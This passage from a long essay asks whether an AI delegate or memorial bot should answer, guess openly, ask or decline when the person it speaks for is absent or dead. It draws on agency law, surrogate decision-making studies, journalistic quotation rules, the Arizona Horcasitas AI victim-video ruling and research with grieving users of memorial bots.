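Timing determines which error is easier to undo. Before the team decides, Dana can fix a refusal by giving the answer. An invented "yes" is harder to fix, because Dana has to take it back in front of everyone who heard it, and some of them may have acted on it. Once the team has signed a contract, both errors are hard to undo. In casual conversation, the chance to contribute can pass within seconds, and an AAC user who misses it can't tell the joke later.

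Refusal mainly harms the represented person, and sometimes a group that needed the information. Invention can harm them too, along with anyone the statement is about, which is a reason to be stricter about it. Dana can choose to risk going unheard, but can't decide for the supplier that it should risk being misled by the delegate.

Finally, it matters whether the person sees the words before others do. An AAC user can usually reject a suggestion before the device speaks it, provided that nobody else is reading the screen. Dana can correct the delegate only after the meeting, and a dead person can't correct anything. A guess that helps as a suggestion on a screen can therefore do harm as a statement in a meeting.

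### When refusal is the worse error

Refusing is clearly worse than answering when the record answers the question and the audience is entitled to know. If the delegate quotes Dana's email about the late deliveries and gives its date, there is little risk of misrepresenting Dana. Staying silent withholds what Dana would have wanted the team to hear.

Declining to answer is also worse when the group can't wait and the record gives good grounds for an inference. Suppose a new bidder with a history of late deliveries appears on the day of the decision, and Dana can't be reached. The delegate could say, "Dana hasn't seen this bid, but objected to another supplier over late deliveries, so I'd expect an objection here too." The team can then decide how much weight to give that inference. If the delegate declined to comment, the team would have to decide without that evidence.

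A wrong suggestion from a communication aid does little harm if the user sees it privately and can dismiss it with one action. Without a suggestion, the user may have to type for another minute or may miss the chance to speak at all. The case for offering a suggestion is weaker if dismissing it takes several tiring actions or if the listener can read it too.

The June deadline is different, because a guess can't replace Dana's consent. The delegate should tell the supplier that it can't accept the deadline without Dana's approval, pass the question on to Dana, and say when the supplier can expect an answer.

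## What do human representatives do when a person's wishes are unknown?

People who speak or act for others have rules for when their instructions or evidence are incomplete. A buyer who can't reach the client, a daughter deciding on her father's treatment and a reporter whose source hasn't called back all face a version of the problem Dana's assistant has with June. Their rules differ, partly because some of them have to act anyway while others can leave the question unanswered.

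### Agents and the reasonable reading

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules for agents and the principals they act for. An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has expressed, that the principal wants it done. This rule, unlike the one for apparent authority, concerns what the agent may properly do.

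No principal can spell out every step, so an agent may take unstated steps that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them at the time. In Open Casebook's example, someone asked to repair a car's brakes doesn't need the owner to approve each turn of the wrench, but opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology would go far beyond the job.

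Implied authority can cover matters the principal never thought about. The American Law Institute reports an appeals court case about homeowners whose roofers had opened packs of shingles. The wrapping carried purchase terms, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration instead of court. The judges held that accepting those terms was incidental to the roofers' job, so the homeowners couldn't plead ignorance of them, and their views on arbitration made no difference.

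The rule therefore suits an assistant's routine actions better than its statements about a person. If Dana has told it to arrange a site visit next week, it can pick Tuesday, but it can't then write that Dana prefers Tuesdays. Accepting the June deadline is a bigger step because it would commit a whole team's work, and an agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority. A human deputy told only to answer the mail couldn't accept the deadline.

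Authority can also end without anyone cancelling it, when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. For example, Dana's instruction to accept any summer date might no longer cover June once the project had doubled in size.

Agents must also make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want to know, and an agent who asks for consent to a conflict of interest must disclose everything material to that choice. The law doesn't require agents to check with the principal before every step, but an agent who could easily have asked and guessed instead will struggle to show that the guess was reasonable. Dana's assistant should therefore forward the supplier's question even if it thinks it knows the answer.

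Software can't be a legal agent, so these rules can serve only as a standard for designing and judging it. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on AI systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Dana can ask a human deputy why June seemed acceptable, and the deputy could lose their job over a bad decision. If the deputy is an AI assistant, Dana needs a record of which email it relied on.

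### The surrogate's order of standards

An agent's authority normally ends when the principal loses the capacity to decide, unless a written document provides otherwise. Medicine has to deal with what happens next. According to Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack decision-making capacity when key decisions come up. A surrogate, often a relative, then decides in this order:

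1. Follow the wishes the patient expressed while still able to decide, ideally in an advance directive, a document written for this purpose.
2. If there are none, choose as the patient would have chosen, judging by the patient's values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. This is substituted judgment.
3. If nobody knows anything relevant, choose what would benefit the patient most, by the standard of a reasonable person.

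An expressed wish takes priority over even a very accurate prediction. Funer and Hempeler, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, argue that this is because someone who writes a directive makes a decision, while a prediction is only evidence of what they might decide.

The third standard, best interests, is a poor fit for an AI speaking for someone. A surrogate who falls back on it no longer claims to know what the patient wanted. If Dana's assistant argued in Dana's name for whatever was best for Dana, the audience would attribute to Dana an opinion that Dana might not hold.

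### Cruzan and the standard of evidence

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong the evidence for a substituted judgment must be. Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted to end her artificial feeding. Their main evidence was a "somewhat serious" conversation in which Cruzan, then 25, had told a housemate that she wouldn't want to live on if sick or injured unless she could live "at least halfway normally".

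Missouri's highest court found the conversation unreliable as evidence of what she wanted. It required clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" test used in most civil cases. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require this, and that no state had to accept a family's substituted judgment without substantial proof that it reflected the patient's views. Other states could still accept weaker evidence.

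The judges noted that Cruzan's remarks about not wanting to live as a "vegetable" hadn't dealt with withdrawing treatment, food or water. They also reasoned that a mistaken decision to continue treatment might later be corrected, but a mistaken withdrawal could not. Justice Brennan, dissenting, replied that from the patient's point of view either mistake is irrevocable. Later that year, former colleagues of Cruzan's came forward with accounts of other conversations with her, and a Missouri judge let her parents stop the feeding.

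LSU Law's *The U.S. Supreme Court’s Ruling* compares Missouri's rule with the law of wills. States bar oral testimony about what a dead person wanted because that person can't contest it, and courts came to believe such testimony encouraged fraud and family conflict. Dana can contest a false report, but only after learning of it.

The useful part of *Cruzan* for an AI delegate is its comparison of mistakes. Wrongly holding back on June is usually easier to correct than wrongly agreeing to it, but only until the supplier gives the slot to somebody else. After that, holding back may also be irreversible, which is Brennan's point on a smaller scale.

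### How often surrogates are right

Because an unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate chose correctly, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a healthy person, ask which treatments they would want, and have their surrogate predict the answers. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report that their 2006 review combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 predictions, and found that surrogates were right about 68% of the time. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

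Even these modest figures can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs given hypothetical stroke scenarios, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of patients' choices between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have scored 97.5%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across four scenarios.

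Evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps surrogates predict a person's wishes. One study in the dementia review linked earlier discussions to much better predictions. *I Wish I Knew* describes other research in which these discussions didn't clearly improve accuracy but made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. A familiar name can similarly make a language model less likely to respond that it doesn't know.

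Surrogates' own preferences also affect their decisions, much as digital twins drift towards the opinions of the underlying model. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. So even a human who is close to someone may not represent them well, and an AI doesn't have to be perfect to be worth consulting.

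### A model trained on the patient's own writing

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, gender and background. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) instead proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how certain they would be.

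In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that the model adds nothing, whether or not the patient's writing contains their view. If it does, the family can read that view directly, with its date and context. If it doesn't, the model fills the gap with general patterns from its original training and may still sound like the patient. The family can't tell which has happened, because a fine-tuned model doesn't show where its answers come from.

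Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who for most of her life belonged to a church that opposed withdrawing life support. She often supported that view in her writing. Recently she confided doubts to a friend while still telling her family what they expected to hear. A fine-tuned model would probably repeat the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani prefers a search tool that finds Alice's statements and shows them word for word, sorted for and against treatment, with dates and links.

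A lot of evidence falls between a stated wish and nothing. For example, one of the tool's sample results for Alice is "My faith is a big part of who I am", from an email to new colleagues. The tool classifies this as a reason to continue treatment, which is already an interpretation. The tool may also expose private messages, including other people's. But the family can see when a search finds nothing, and they can dispute how the tool classifies what it does find.

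Earp and colleagues had themselves warned that a model's confident tone could lead people to rely on it too much, and had suggested that it report its uncertainty. Their fuller reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), adds that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions, for example by citing an email in which the patient reacted to a friend's father having a stroke. The P4 would also be one source among several, and surrogates and doctors would remain responsible for the decision.

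The reply also changes what the model should predict to the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even where fear would have led the patient to choose otherwise. Its example is a patient who refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles. Overriding that fear may be humane in a hospital, but a delegate that did the same would become a trustee. Suppose Dana always gives in to pushy suppliers and regrets it. An assistant that refused them because of Dana's deeper values might help Dana, but it wouldn't be reporting what Dana would say.

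As of April 2026, the P4's inventors hadn't finished or formally tested a prototype. The nearest test is in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine. They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another the kind of data found in health records, and a third more information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. This result is encouraging, but the study covered only one yes-or-no question, and the models learned from survey answers rather than from people's own writing.

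Earp and colleagues also point to Park and colleagues' digital twins, and suggest that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates manage. The 85% is a normalised score. The raw accuracy is about two in three, which is close to the surrogates' 68%, though the twins and the surrogates were tested on different questions.

Patients and relatives may want different things from such a tool. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but many thought surrogates should decide how to use it. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often surrogates don't know their wishes. The simplest solution is to ask the person in advance. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, two of the P4's commentators, suggest having the model draft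 an advance directive that the person can correct while still able to. Dana's assistant could do the same before the leave by listing the questions it expects and its best guesses at the answers, and any answer Dana confirmed would become part of the record.

### Quotation marks and Thucydides

Journalists have a stricter rule about a person's words. Readers take quotation marks to mean that the person said exactly what is inside them, and the Associated Press, whose style guide many newsrooms follow, tells reporters not to alter a quotation even to fix minor grammatical errors. Courts are a little more lenient, as *Masson* showed. A reporter who knows only the gist can paraphrase it without quotation marks.

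Newspapers also have stock phrases for when they don't have a person's comment. "Could not be reached for comment" means the reporter tried and failed to contact the person, while "declined to comment" means the person chose not to answer. Neither phrase indicates what the person thinks, and readers don't take the missing comment for agreement. An AI delegate could adopt this convention almost unchanged.

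Ancient historians worked differently. Thucydides, who wrote about the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC, explains in book 1, chapter 22 that he had heard some of the speeches himself and relied on informants for others, but nobody could remember them word for word. So he wrote what he thought the occasion called for, in each speaker's own voice, while keeping as close as possible to the overall sense of what the speaker had really said.

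Scholars still argue about how those two aims fit together, since what an occasion calls for may not be what anyone said. The hardest case is the dialogue at Melos, a private negotiation that took place while Thucydides was in exile. He disclosed his method only once, near the start of a long book. Someone who reads a line of Pericles on a poster may not know that the wording may be Thucydides's own.

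Like Thucydides, a language model that fills a gap writes what the occasion seems to call for. But Thucydides claimed to know roughly what the speaker had said, and the model doesn't know even that much. His rule might allow Dana's assistant to reword a decision Dana had explained on the phone, if the supplier knew about the practice, but it wouldn't allow the assistant to make up the decision.

### Speaking for people who never appointed you

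In 1895 Booker T. Washington told an audience of Black and white Southerners in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly", and promised white Southerners that Black Americans would patiently help them. Nobody had elected him to make that promise. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), Wendy Salkin asks what such informal representatives owe the people they speak for.

In Salkin's account, audiences create these representatives by treating them as such, for instance by inviting them to stand in for a group or relying on what they say about it. The speaker needn't want the role or even know about it. Dana's assistant could become her spokesperson in a similar way. The employer may have set it up only to handle scheduling, but colleagues might start asking it what Dana thinks and copying its replies into the minutes. It should then tell them that it can't fill that role.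 Salkin also holds that audiences should have reason to believe a speaker is knowledgeable, willing and authorised before treating them as a representative.

Salkin argues that representatives of oppressed or marginalised groups must consult the people they represent, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. Salkin's earlier article, *Democracy within, justice without* (2021), explains that when people are hard to reach, representatives must make their best effort to do this. The organisers of the Montgomery bus boycott couldn't talk to some 40,000 Black riders one by one, so they consulted leaders from different parts of the community. Someone who speaks for prisoners might ask their families or lawyers. If representatives can't consult people beforehand, they have a stronger duty to let those people object afterwards. Silence may be some evidence of agreement,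 but people may also stay silent because they are afraid to speak.

Salkin also holds that a representative needs the group's authorisation to make concessions for it. Washington's pledge would not meet that requirement, and neither would accepting June on a guess.

This moral argument is about groups, often ones with little power, and needs some adjustment to apply to a single person. A colleague who knows Dana well is a poor substitute for Dana, as the surrogate studies suggest, and Dana is only on leave. The duty to report back is easier to apply. After each meeting, the assistant could send Dana a list of what it said in Dana's name, so that Dana doesn't have to discover a mistake by chance.

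### Can a best guess be the person's own word?

The four traditions share some rules. A representative starts with what the person has expressed, and asks them while that is still possible. Evidence of the person's wishes on one subject doesn't automatically settle their wishes on another. A representative also needs stronger grounds to give up something important than to handle a detail, though American states have disagreed about how strong those grounds must be.

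Human representatives differ in whether they may present a best guess as the person's own word. An agent often may, in effect, because the agent can sign for the principal and the other party needn't know which terms the principal considered. A surrogate also acts on a guess, but the doctors know that a relative is deciding. A reporter may not put a guess in quotation marks. Thucydides did something close to that, but he told his readers first. Salkin's representatives can argue for what they believe the group wants, but can't concede anything on the group's behalf without authorisation.

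Much of the disagreement arises because different audiences need different things. Someone who deals with an agent needs a binding decision, and the law can provide one by holding the principal responsible for it. A hospital must either continue treatment or stop, so a careful guess about the patient's wishes may be the best guide available. A newspaper reader wants to know what the person said, and can't learn that from a guess, even if the representative had the authority to make it.

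An AI assistant may need more than one of these rules in a single email. "Tuesday at ten works" is an arrangement, which the assistant can make if Dana has left such arrangements to it. "Dana thinks your price is fair" reports someone's opinion, so the reporter's rule should apply even if the assistant's guess is good. "Dana accepts June" is both a commitment and a report, and the assistant has no authority to make the commitment and no statement from Dana to support the report.

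## What should a memorial bot say about matters the dead person never addressed?

Dana can correct the assistant's mistakes after coming back from leave, but the person a memorial bot imitates can't answer questions or object to mistakes, so an invention may never be corrected. The audience may also want the invention. A supplier would be angry to learn that the assistant made up Dana's acceptance of June, but a son who asks a bot whether his mother forgave him may want a yes more than the truth. Few legal systems protect the dead from invented opinions, so operators have little legal reason to hold back.

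An American court has, however, ruled on what can happen when an audience with power over someone else hears such an invention.

### State v. Horcasitas

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed 37-year-old Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. After relatives and friends spoke at the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the judge, the family and Horcasitas.

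Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, describes the video. The likeness first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile, then called the video "a true representation" of who he had been. It told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also included real footage of Pelkey.

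Wales, not a language model, wrote these words, as she told Matthew Gault of 404 Media for *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026). AI supplied Pelkey's face and voice. Wales was filling a gap that no record could have filled, because Pelkey never had the chance to say what he thought of the man who killed him.

The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and consistent with what he had heard about Pelkey's character, and said he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. The family had asked for it, according to KSL's *He was killed in a road-rage shooting*. Lang then imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter, the most he could give because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had requested nine years and the defence seven.

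Horcasitas appealed, arguing that a lifelike recreation gave the words undeserved authority and put undue emotional weight on the judge. The state replied that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, the two had been close, and it was consistent with a statement Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read in court. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos courts see at sentencing, as Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports.

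This is close to a surrogate's substituted judgment, and it may have been quite good evidence of what Pelkey would have wanted. But on 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and vacated the sentence. The court objected mainly to how the video presented Wales's belief.

The three judges wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family thought Pelkey would have said and his own voice and opinions. If Wales had told Judge Lang that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, Lang could have weighed this as a sister's opinion, considering how well she knew her brother and what she hoped for from the hearing. When the likeness said it, Lang took it as Pelkey's own view. He even treated the lack of a request for the maximum sentence as information about Pelkey, although it showed only that Wales had left such a request out of the script.

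The video opened with a notice that it was AI-generated, but the judges wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error," referring to the video's claim to be a true representation. It isn't clear whether they would have accepted a video that made no such claim and reminded viewers throughout that the words were Wales's. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, sees the problem as one of attribution, because the video presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim, even though the notice disclosed that the images were artificial. On that reading, a better-worded notice might not have been enough.

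The least certain part of the ruling is the harm to Horcasitas, because it's not obvious how a likeness that offered him forgiveness would lead to a longer sentence. The judges accepted that the record didn't show precisely how the video affected Lang's decision, but they had no doubt that it played a role and concluded that it made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. A warm, merciful victim may make the loss feel greater, whatever he asks for. Wales told KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026) that her goal had been to humanise her brother, and she told Gault that she had wanted to sway the judge.

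Some evidence points the other way. Wales says that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, though the excerpt in the ruling shows him referring to it several times. In Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025), the defence lawyer also pointed out that Lang let the manslaughter sentence run at the same time as an endangerment sentence of more than two years. Horcasitas therefore faced less time overall than the state had requested.

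Wales plans to read the same script aloud at the new hearing, which had no date as of early October 2026. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she told Gault. Under the court's reasoning, that change matters a great deal because the judge will see who is speaking. Introducing the script with "I believe Chris would have said" would make the distance between her words and his even clearer.

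### How far a sentencing ruling reaches

The decision is a precedent in Arizona, but courts in other states can ignore it. The judges noted that no earlier case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim at sentencing. The decision concerns the fairness of a criminal sentence, so it doesn't stop a family from making such a video, playing it at a funeral or talking to a bot at home. Because Horcasitas hadn't objected at the time, the judges looked only for fundamental error, which is harder to prove than an ordinary mistake. A defendant who does object at the time should have an easier case.

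The ruling doesn't cover model-generated text, but a court that rejects a script written by the victim's sister is unlikely to accept a model's guess in the victim's voice.

The judges had no objection to the real footage. They compared the AI video with photographs from an earlier murder case, *State v. Rose*, that showed a dead police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to the limit of what a sentencing judge may see, but they recorded a real event. So Pelkey's family could still have shown real footage of him, read out what he wrote and told the judge what they believed he would have felt, but they could not use an imitation of his face and voice to express that belief.

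The same reasoning applies outside court whenever an audience has to decide something that affects other people. Suppose three siblings disagree about who should have their mother's piano, and one of them asks a memorial bot. If it answers "I always wanted Anna to have it", the other two have to dispute what sounds like their mother's own wish, even though the bot invented it and it deserves even less weight than the oral testimony that the law of wills excludes. The bot would do better to report that she left no instructions about the piano but paid for Anna's lessons, so that the siblings can discuss what that means.

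### What mourners prefer

Most people who use a memorial bot want to talk to someone they miss, not to decide anything about anyone else. For that purpose, the evidence favours the kind of speech the Arizona court rejected.

The University of Colorado Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost* describes a 2026 study by Jack Manning, Jed Brubaker and colleagues at the university. They recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a close relative or friend. A facilitator interviewed each participant on video about the dead person, while a second researcher fed the details into a language model and built a bot on the spot. Participants then chatted with two versions of the bot, for about 20 minutes each. One spoke as the dead person ("I remember going to the beach together") and the other spoke about them ("She loved going to the beach with you").

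Participants consistently preferred the bot that spoke as the dead person to the one that spoke about the dead person. Some treated the second bot as if it were the first. When it asked whether a participant wanted their grandfather's advice on anything, the participant replied, "Grandpa, what would you want to tell me if you were here?" All 16 participants said they would use one of the bots again, though Manning had expected people to find them creepy.

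The users were willing to overlook occasional factual errors, but not a bot that spoke unlike the person it represented. One man nearly ended his session when the bot called him "champ", a word his stepfather would never have used. Brubaker says a bot could get a grandmother's date of birth wrong without much damage, but getting her slang right had a powerful effect.

A mourner can immediately notice when a bot uses an endearment the person never used, but has much more trouble spotting an invented event, especially one from before the mourner was born or from a part of the person's life the mourner never saw. A company that improved its bot by asking customers how satisfied they were would keep getting better at imitating the voice but have little reason to check the facts, so the bot's inventions would become more convincing.

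The study is weaker evidence that mourners don't mind invented facts. Sixteen volunteers each had two short conversations, with a facilitator ready to step in and an operator adjusting the bot behind the scenes. Each bot drew on a brief interview with the participant, so its true statements mostly repeated what the participant had just told the researchers. Someone who isn't bothered by a wrong birthday after 20 minutes might feel differently on learning, after a year, that a treasured story about their grandmother was invented.

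### How mourners fill the gaps themselves

People who used such bots for longer helped invent what the bots said. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a bot of a dead person for at least a month, and in some cases for two years. Most of the dead were parents or grandparents. Seventeen users talked with Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, sometimes alongside other tools, so rules that applied only to specialised memorial services would miss many of these conversations.

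The users chose what to tell the bot about the person who had died. One woman gave it her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out anything that might shame the family. This protected her grandmother's privacy, but it also left gaps that the bot couldn't detect.

Users then corrected replies that felt wrong. "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way," one told her father's bot. Such corrections can improve the likeness, but they also move it towards the user's own view of the person. A brother who remembered their father differently might have corrected the same reply the opposite way. If the system saves a correction without noting who made it, one child's view of the father becomes part of his record.

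Some users explained errors away. When a bot speaking as one user's uncle forgot things, the user put it down to his uncle's age. A bot that says "I don't remember that day" seems honest about a gap in its records, but a mourner may take it to mean that the dead person had forgotten the day. "She left nothing about that day" describes the record and is hard to mistake for a sign that she had forgotten.

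Users also used their imagination where the bot reached a limit, and in one case the limit itself moved the user. A bot speaking as a woman's grandmother said it wanted to hug her, then added, "I can only hug you in emptiness, I'm sorry." The woman told Li and Lan that her emotions surged and she apologised to her grandmother. This is a single example, and it concerns the bot's lack of a body rather than a gap in its knowledge, but it suggests that reminding users what the bot is doesn't always spoil the comfort.

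### Comfort and false memory

The clearest warning in the interviews comes from the woman who had kept the family's secrets out of the record. When she showed her grandmother's bot an old photograph, it replied that the day had been very windy and that it had told her to wear her scarf, but she had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She had no memory of this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up.

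She couldn't ask her grandmother whether the story was true, and the reply gave no source to check. Families also tend to repeat stories like this one. If she told it to her children, they would have no reason to doubt it, and within a generation the whole family could accept it as fact about her grandmother.

Li and Lan also describe how users' memories can change gradually. One user found that talking with the bot strengthened real memories that had become vague. But bots keep returning to whatever the user has told them, so those memories grow stronger while others fade, even if no reply is false. Another user said she would gradually forget her father's stubborn and stern side because she didn't want him to become like that.

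Nobody knows how common or lasting such effects are. Li and Lan relied on what users said in a single interview, and they recruited people online who may have been unusually open to the technology. They cite earlier research in which AI-edited images and videos implanted false memories, so conversation could plausibly do the same. The evidence that bots comfort mourners has similar weaknesses. Most of the 26 users reported relief, but neither study compared users with mourners who had no bot, and Li and Lan say the long-term clinical effects remain unclear. In the Colorado study, almost all the participants who would use a bot again worried about what it might do to other grieving relatives.

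The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because much of the comfort doesn't depend on invented facts. Users valued a familiar way of speaking, a listener available at any hour, and a chance to say things they had never said. The scarf story made the woman doubtful, and the Colorado participants tolerated errors but didn't ask for them. A bot that stopped making up past events would probably still give people most of what they come for.

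Invented feelings are a harder case, because the invention itself may be what comforts the person. One woman Li and Lan interviewed had thought that death might be better for her suffering grandmother, and later felt guilty. When she talked to the bot, it felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real, but it made me feel so better," she said. Like the forgiveness in the Arizona video, this was a guess about what a dead person would have felt. But the woman knew where it came from, it concerned only herself, and no judge relied on it to sentence anyone. Grief therapists sometimes ask a patient to imagine a dead relative's reply for much the same purpose, but the patient supplies the words and so can't mistake them for a message from the relative.

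### Designs that leave the gap open

Suppose a woman divorced last year and asks a bot of her father, who died in 2015, whether he would have approved. He wrote nothing about her marriage, so the bot's answer depends largely on how it was designed.

| Design | Possible reply | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selective bot | "Marriage takes patience," from a wedding toast he gave in 1998 | His words, but about something else |
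| Recorded testimony | "I can't answer that. Please ask me something else." | She learns nothing about his views |
| Generative bot speaking as him | "You did the right thing. I'm proud of you." | Invents his approval |
| Generative bot speaking about him | "He left nothing about your divorce. When his sister left her husband in 2009, he wrote that she had been brave." | He may have felt differently about his daughter |

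The Fredbot is selective and quotes the papers of Fred Kurzweil, a musician who died in 1970, before his granddaughter Amy Kurzweil was born. She had no memories of him for an invented answer to replace, but she also could not check one from memory. Eventually everyone who talks to a memorial bot will be in that position, which is a strong reason to keep the person's real sentences separate from anything a model adds. The selective design does this well, but it always returns some sentence, so it needs a threshold of relevance below which it shows nothing. It should also show the date and occasion of each sentence, so that the daughter can see that the remark about patience came from a toast.

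Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, lets museum visitors ask filmed Holocaust survivors questions. Interviewers ask each survivor a very large number of questions over several days. Software matches a visitor's question to the closest recorded answer, and if it finds no good match, it plays a clip in which the survivor says they can't answer or invites another question. The software can still play the wrong clip, but it can't add an event to anyone's testimony. This restriction is essential because a single made-up detail would help people who deny that the Holocaust happened. The method is expensive, however, and requires a person who is alive, willing and able to sit through days of filming.

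Commercial services take both approaches. HereAfter AI lets people record their voices and add photographs while they are alive, whereas Project December and Séance AI work from journals, posts and messages the dead person left. Researchers on the Synthetic Pasts project, led by Eva Nieto McAvoy of King's College London and Jenny Kidd of Cardiff University, tried such services by uploading their own messages and recordings and talking to the copies. They found the archive-style services rigid, while the generative ones could keep a cheerful tone even when discussing death.

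Their method suggests that anyone who plans to leave a bot behind could question it first, mark what it invented, and record the answers they would like it to give. They can tell when the bot gives them an opinion they don't hold, which mourners can't do. This check wouldn't cover later events, such as a divorce ten years on, but it would show how the bot behaves when it lacks information.

### What consent before death can settle

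Many writers on the subject think nobody should build a bot of a dead person who didn't consent. Li and Lan, citing the philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, connect meaningful consent with preserving the dead person's identity and dignity. Öhman and Floridi compare digital remains to human remains in a museum, which curators must treat with respect even though the dead can't object. On this view, an invented opinion wrongs the dead person even if it harms nobody living.

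A strict consent rule would have prohibited the bot of Roman Mazurenko and probably most of those in Li and Lan's study. Defenders of such bots can reply that families have always told stories about their dead, imagined their advice and spoken to their photographs without permission. That is a good defense of private imagining but a weaker one when a company's software writes the lines, because the family can no longer tell which parts came from the person they knew.

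Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, of the University of Cambridge, argue that the people who will talk to the bot must consent, as well as the person it speaks for. In one of their imagined cases, a dying parent secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to such a bot as a gift to two adult children. One child doesn't want it but keeps receiving messages in the parent's voice, and the contract makes it hard to stop the messages.

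Consent to a bot also doesn't cover everything it might say. While making the video of her brother, Wales found it hard to recreate his laugh because most of the clips had background noise. She then recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her family ever needs clear audio of her voice, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). The recording is good evidence that she wouldn't mind their using her voice, but it doesn't show whether she would want a likeness of her to forgive somebody, back a political candidate or take sides in a family quarrel.

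Consent would be more useful if it worked like an advance directive. A person could allow a bot to read their letters aloud, let it guess about recipes and films if it labels the guesses, and forbid it to speak about religion or an estranged child. They could also say whether relatives may add memories and when the bot should be switched off. Most people will leave no instructions, so operators also need a default for those cases. The safer default is for the bot to report only what the person left on record, because the dead can't withdraw a statement made in their name and the family can still imagine the rest.

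### Answering the mourner

Under that default, the right reply depends on what kind of information is missing. For a past event, the bot should say that it has no record and ask what the user remembers. The grandmother's bot could have responded to the photograph with, "She left no story about this picture. What do you remember of that day?" The answer might be worth saving, as long as the memory file marks it as the granddaughter's recollection and not the grandmother's.

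When the daughter asks for his opinion on something new, such as the divorce, the bot can give her the most relevant thing he did say, with its date, and let her judge whether it applies. A general prediction that he "would have been proud" only adds false authority. If the record supports conflicting answers, the bot should show her the evidence for both, including the letter that will hurt her.

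A question about forgiveness or love needs more careful wording, because a flat "no information" can sound like a rejection. The bot could tell the granddaughter who feels guilty that her grandmother never spoke of this, then show her the messages in which her grandmother thanked her for visiting. If she still wants an imagined reply, there is a reasonable case for giving her one, as long as the bot clearly introduces it as imagined and the system never stores it among her grandmother's words. The bot should not imagine replies when the answer might affect other people's interests, for example by deciding who inherits, who was to blame or how long someone goes to prison. In those cases it should supply only what the dead person actually left, and living people should make any further arguments in their own names.

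## When should the AI answer, guess openly, ask or decline?

Keeping to the record is a reasonable default when the person is dead. Dana will come back from leave and may answer a message before then, so Dana's assistant has more options. Its choice should depend on how likely a guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and whether waiting would do any harm.

### Three policies

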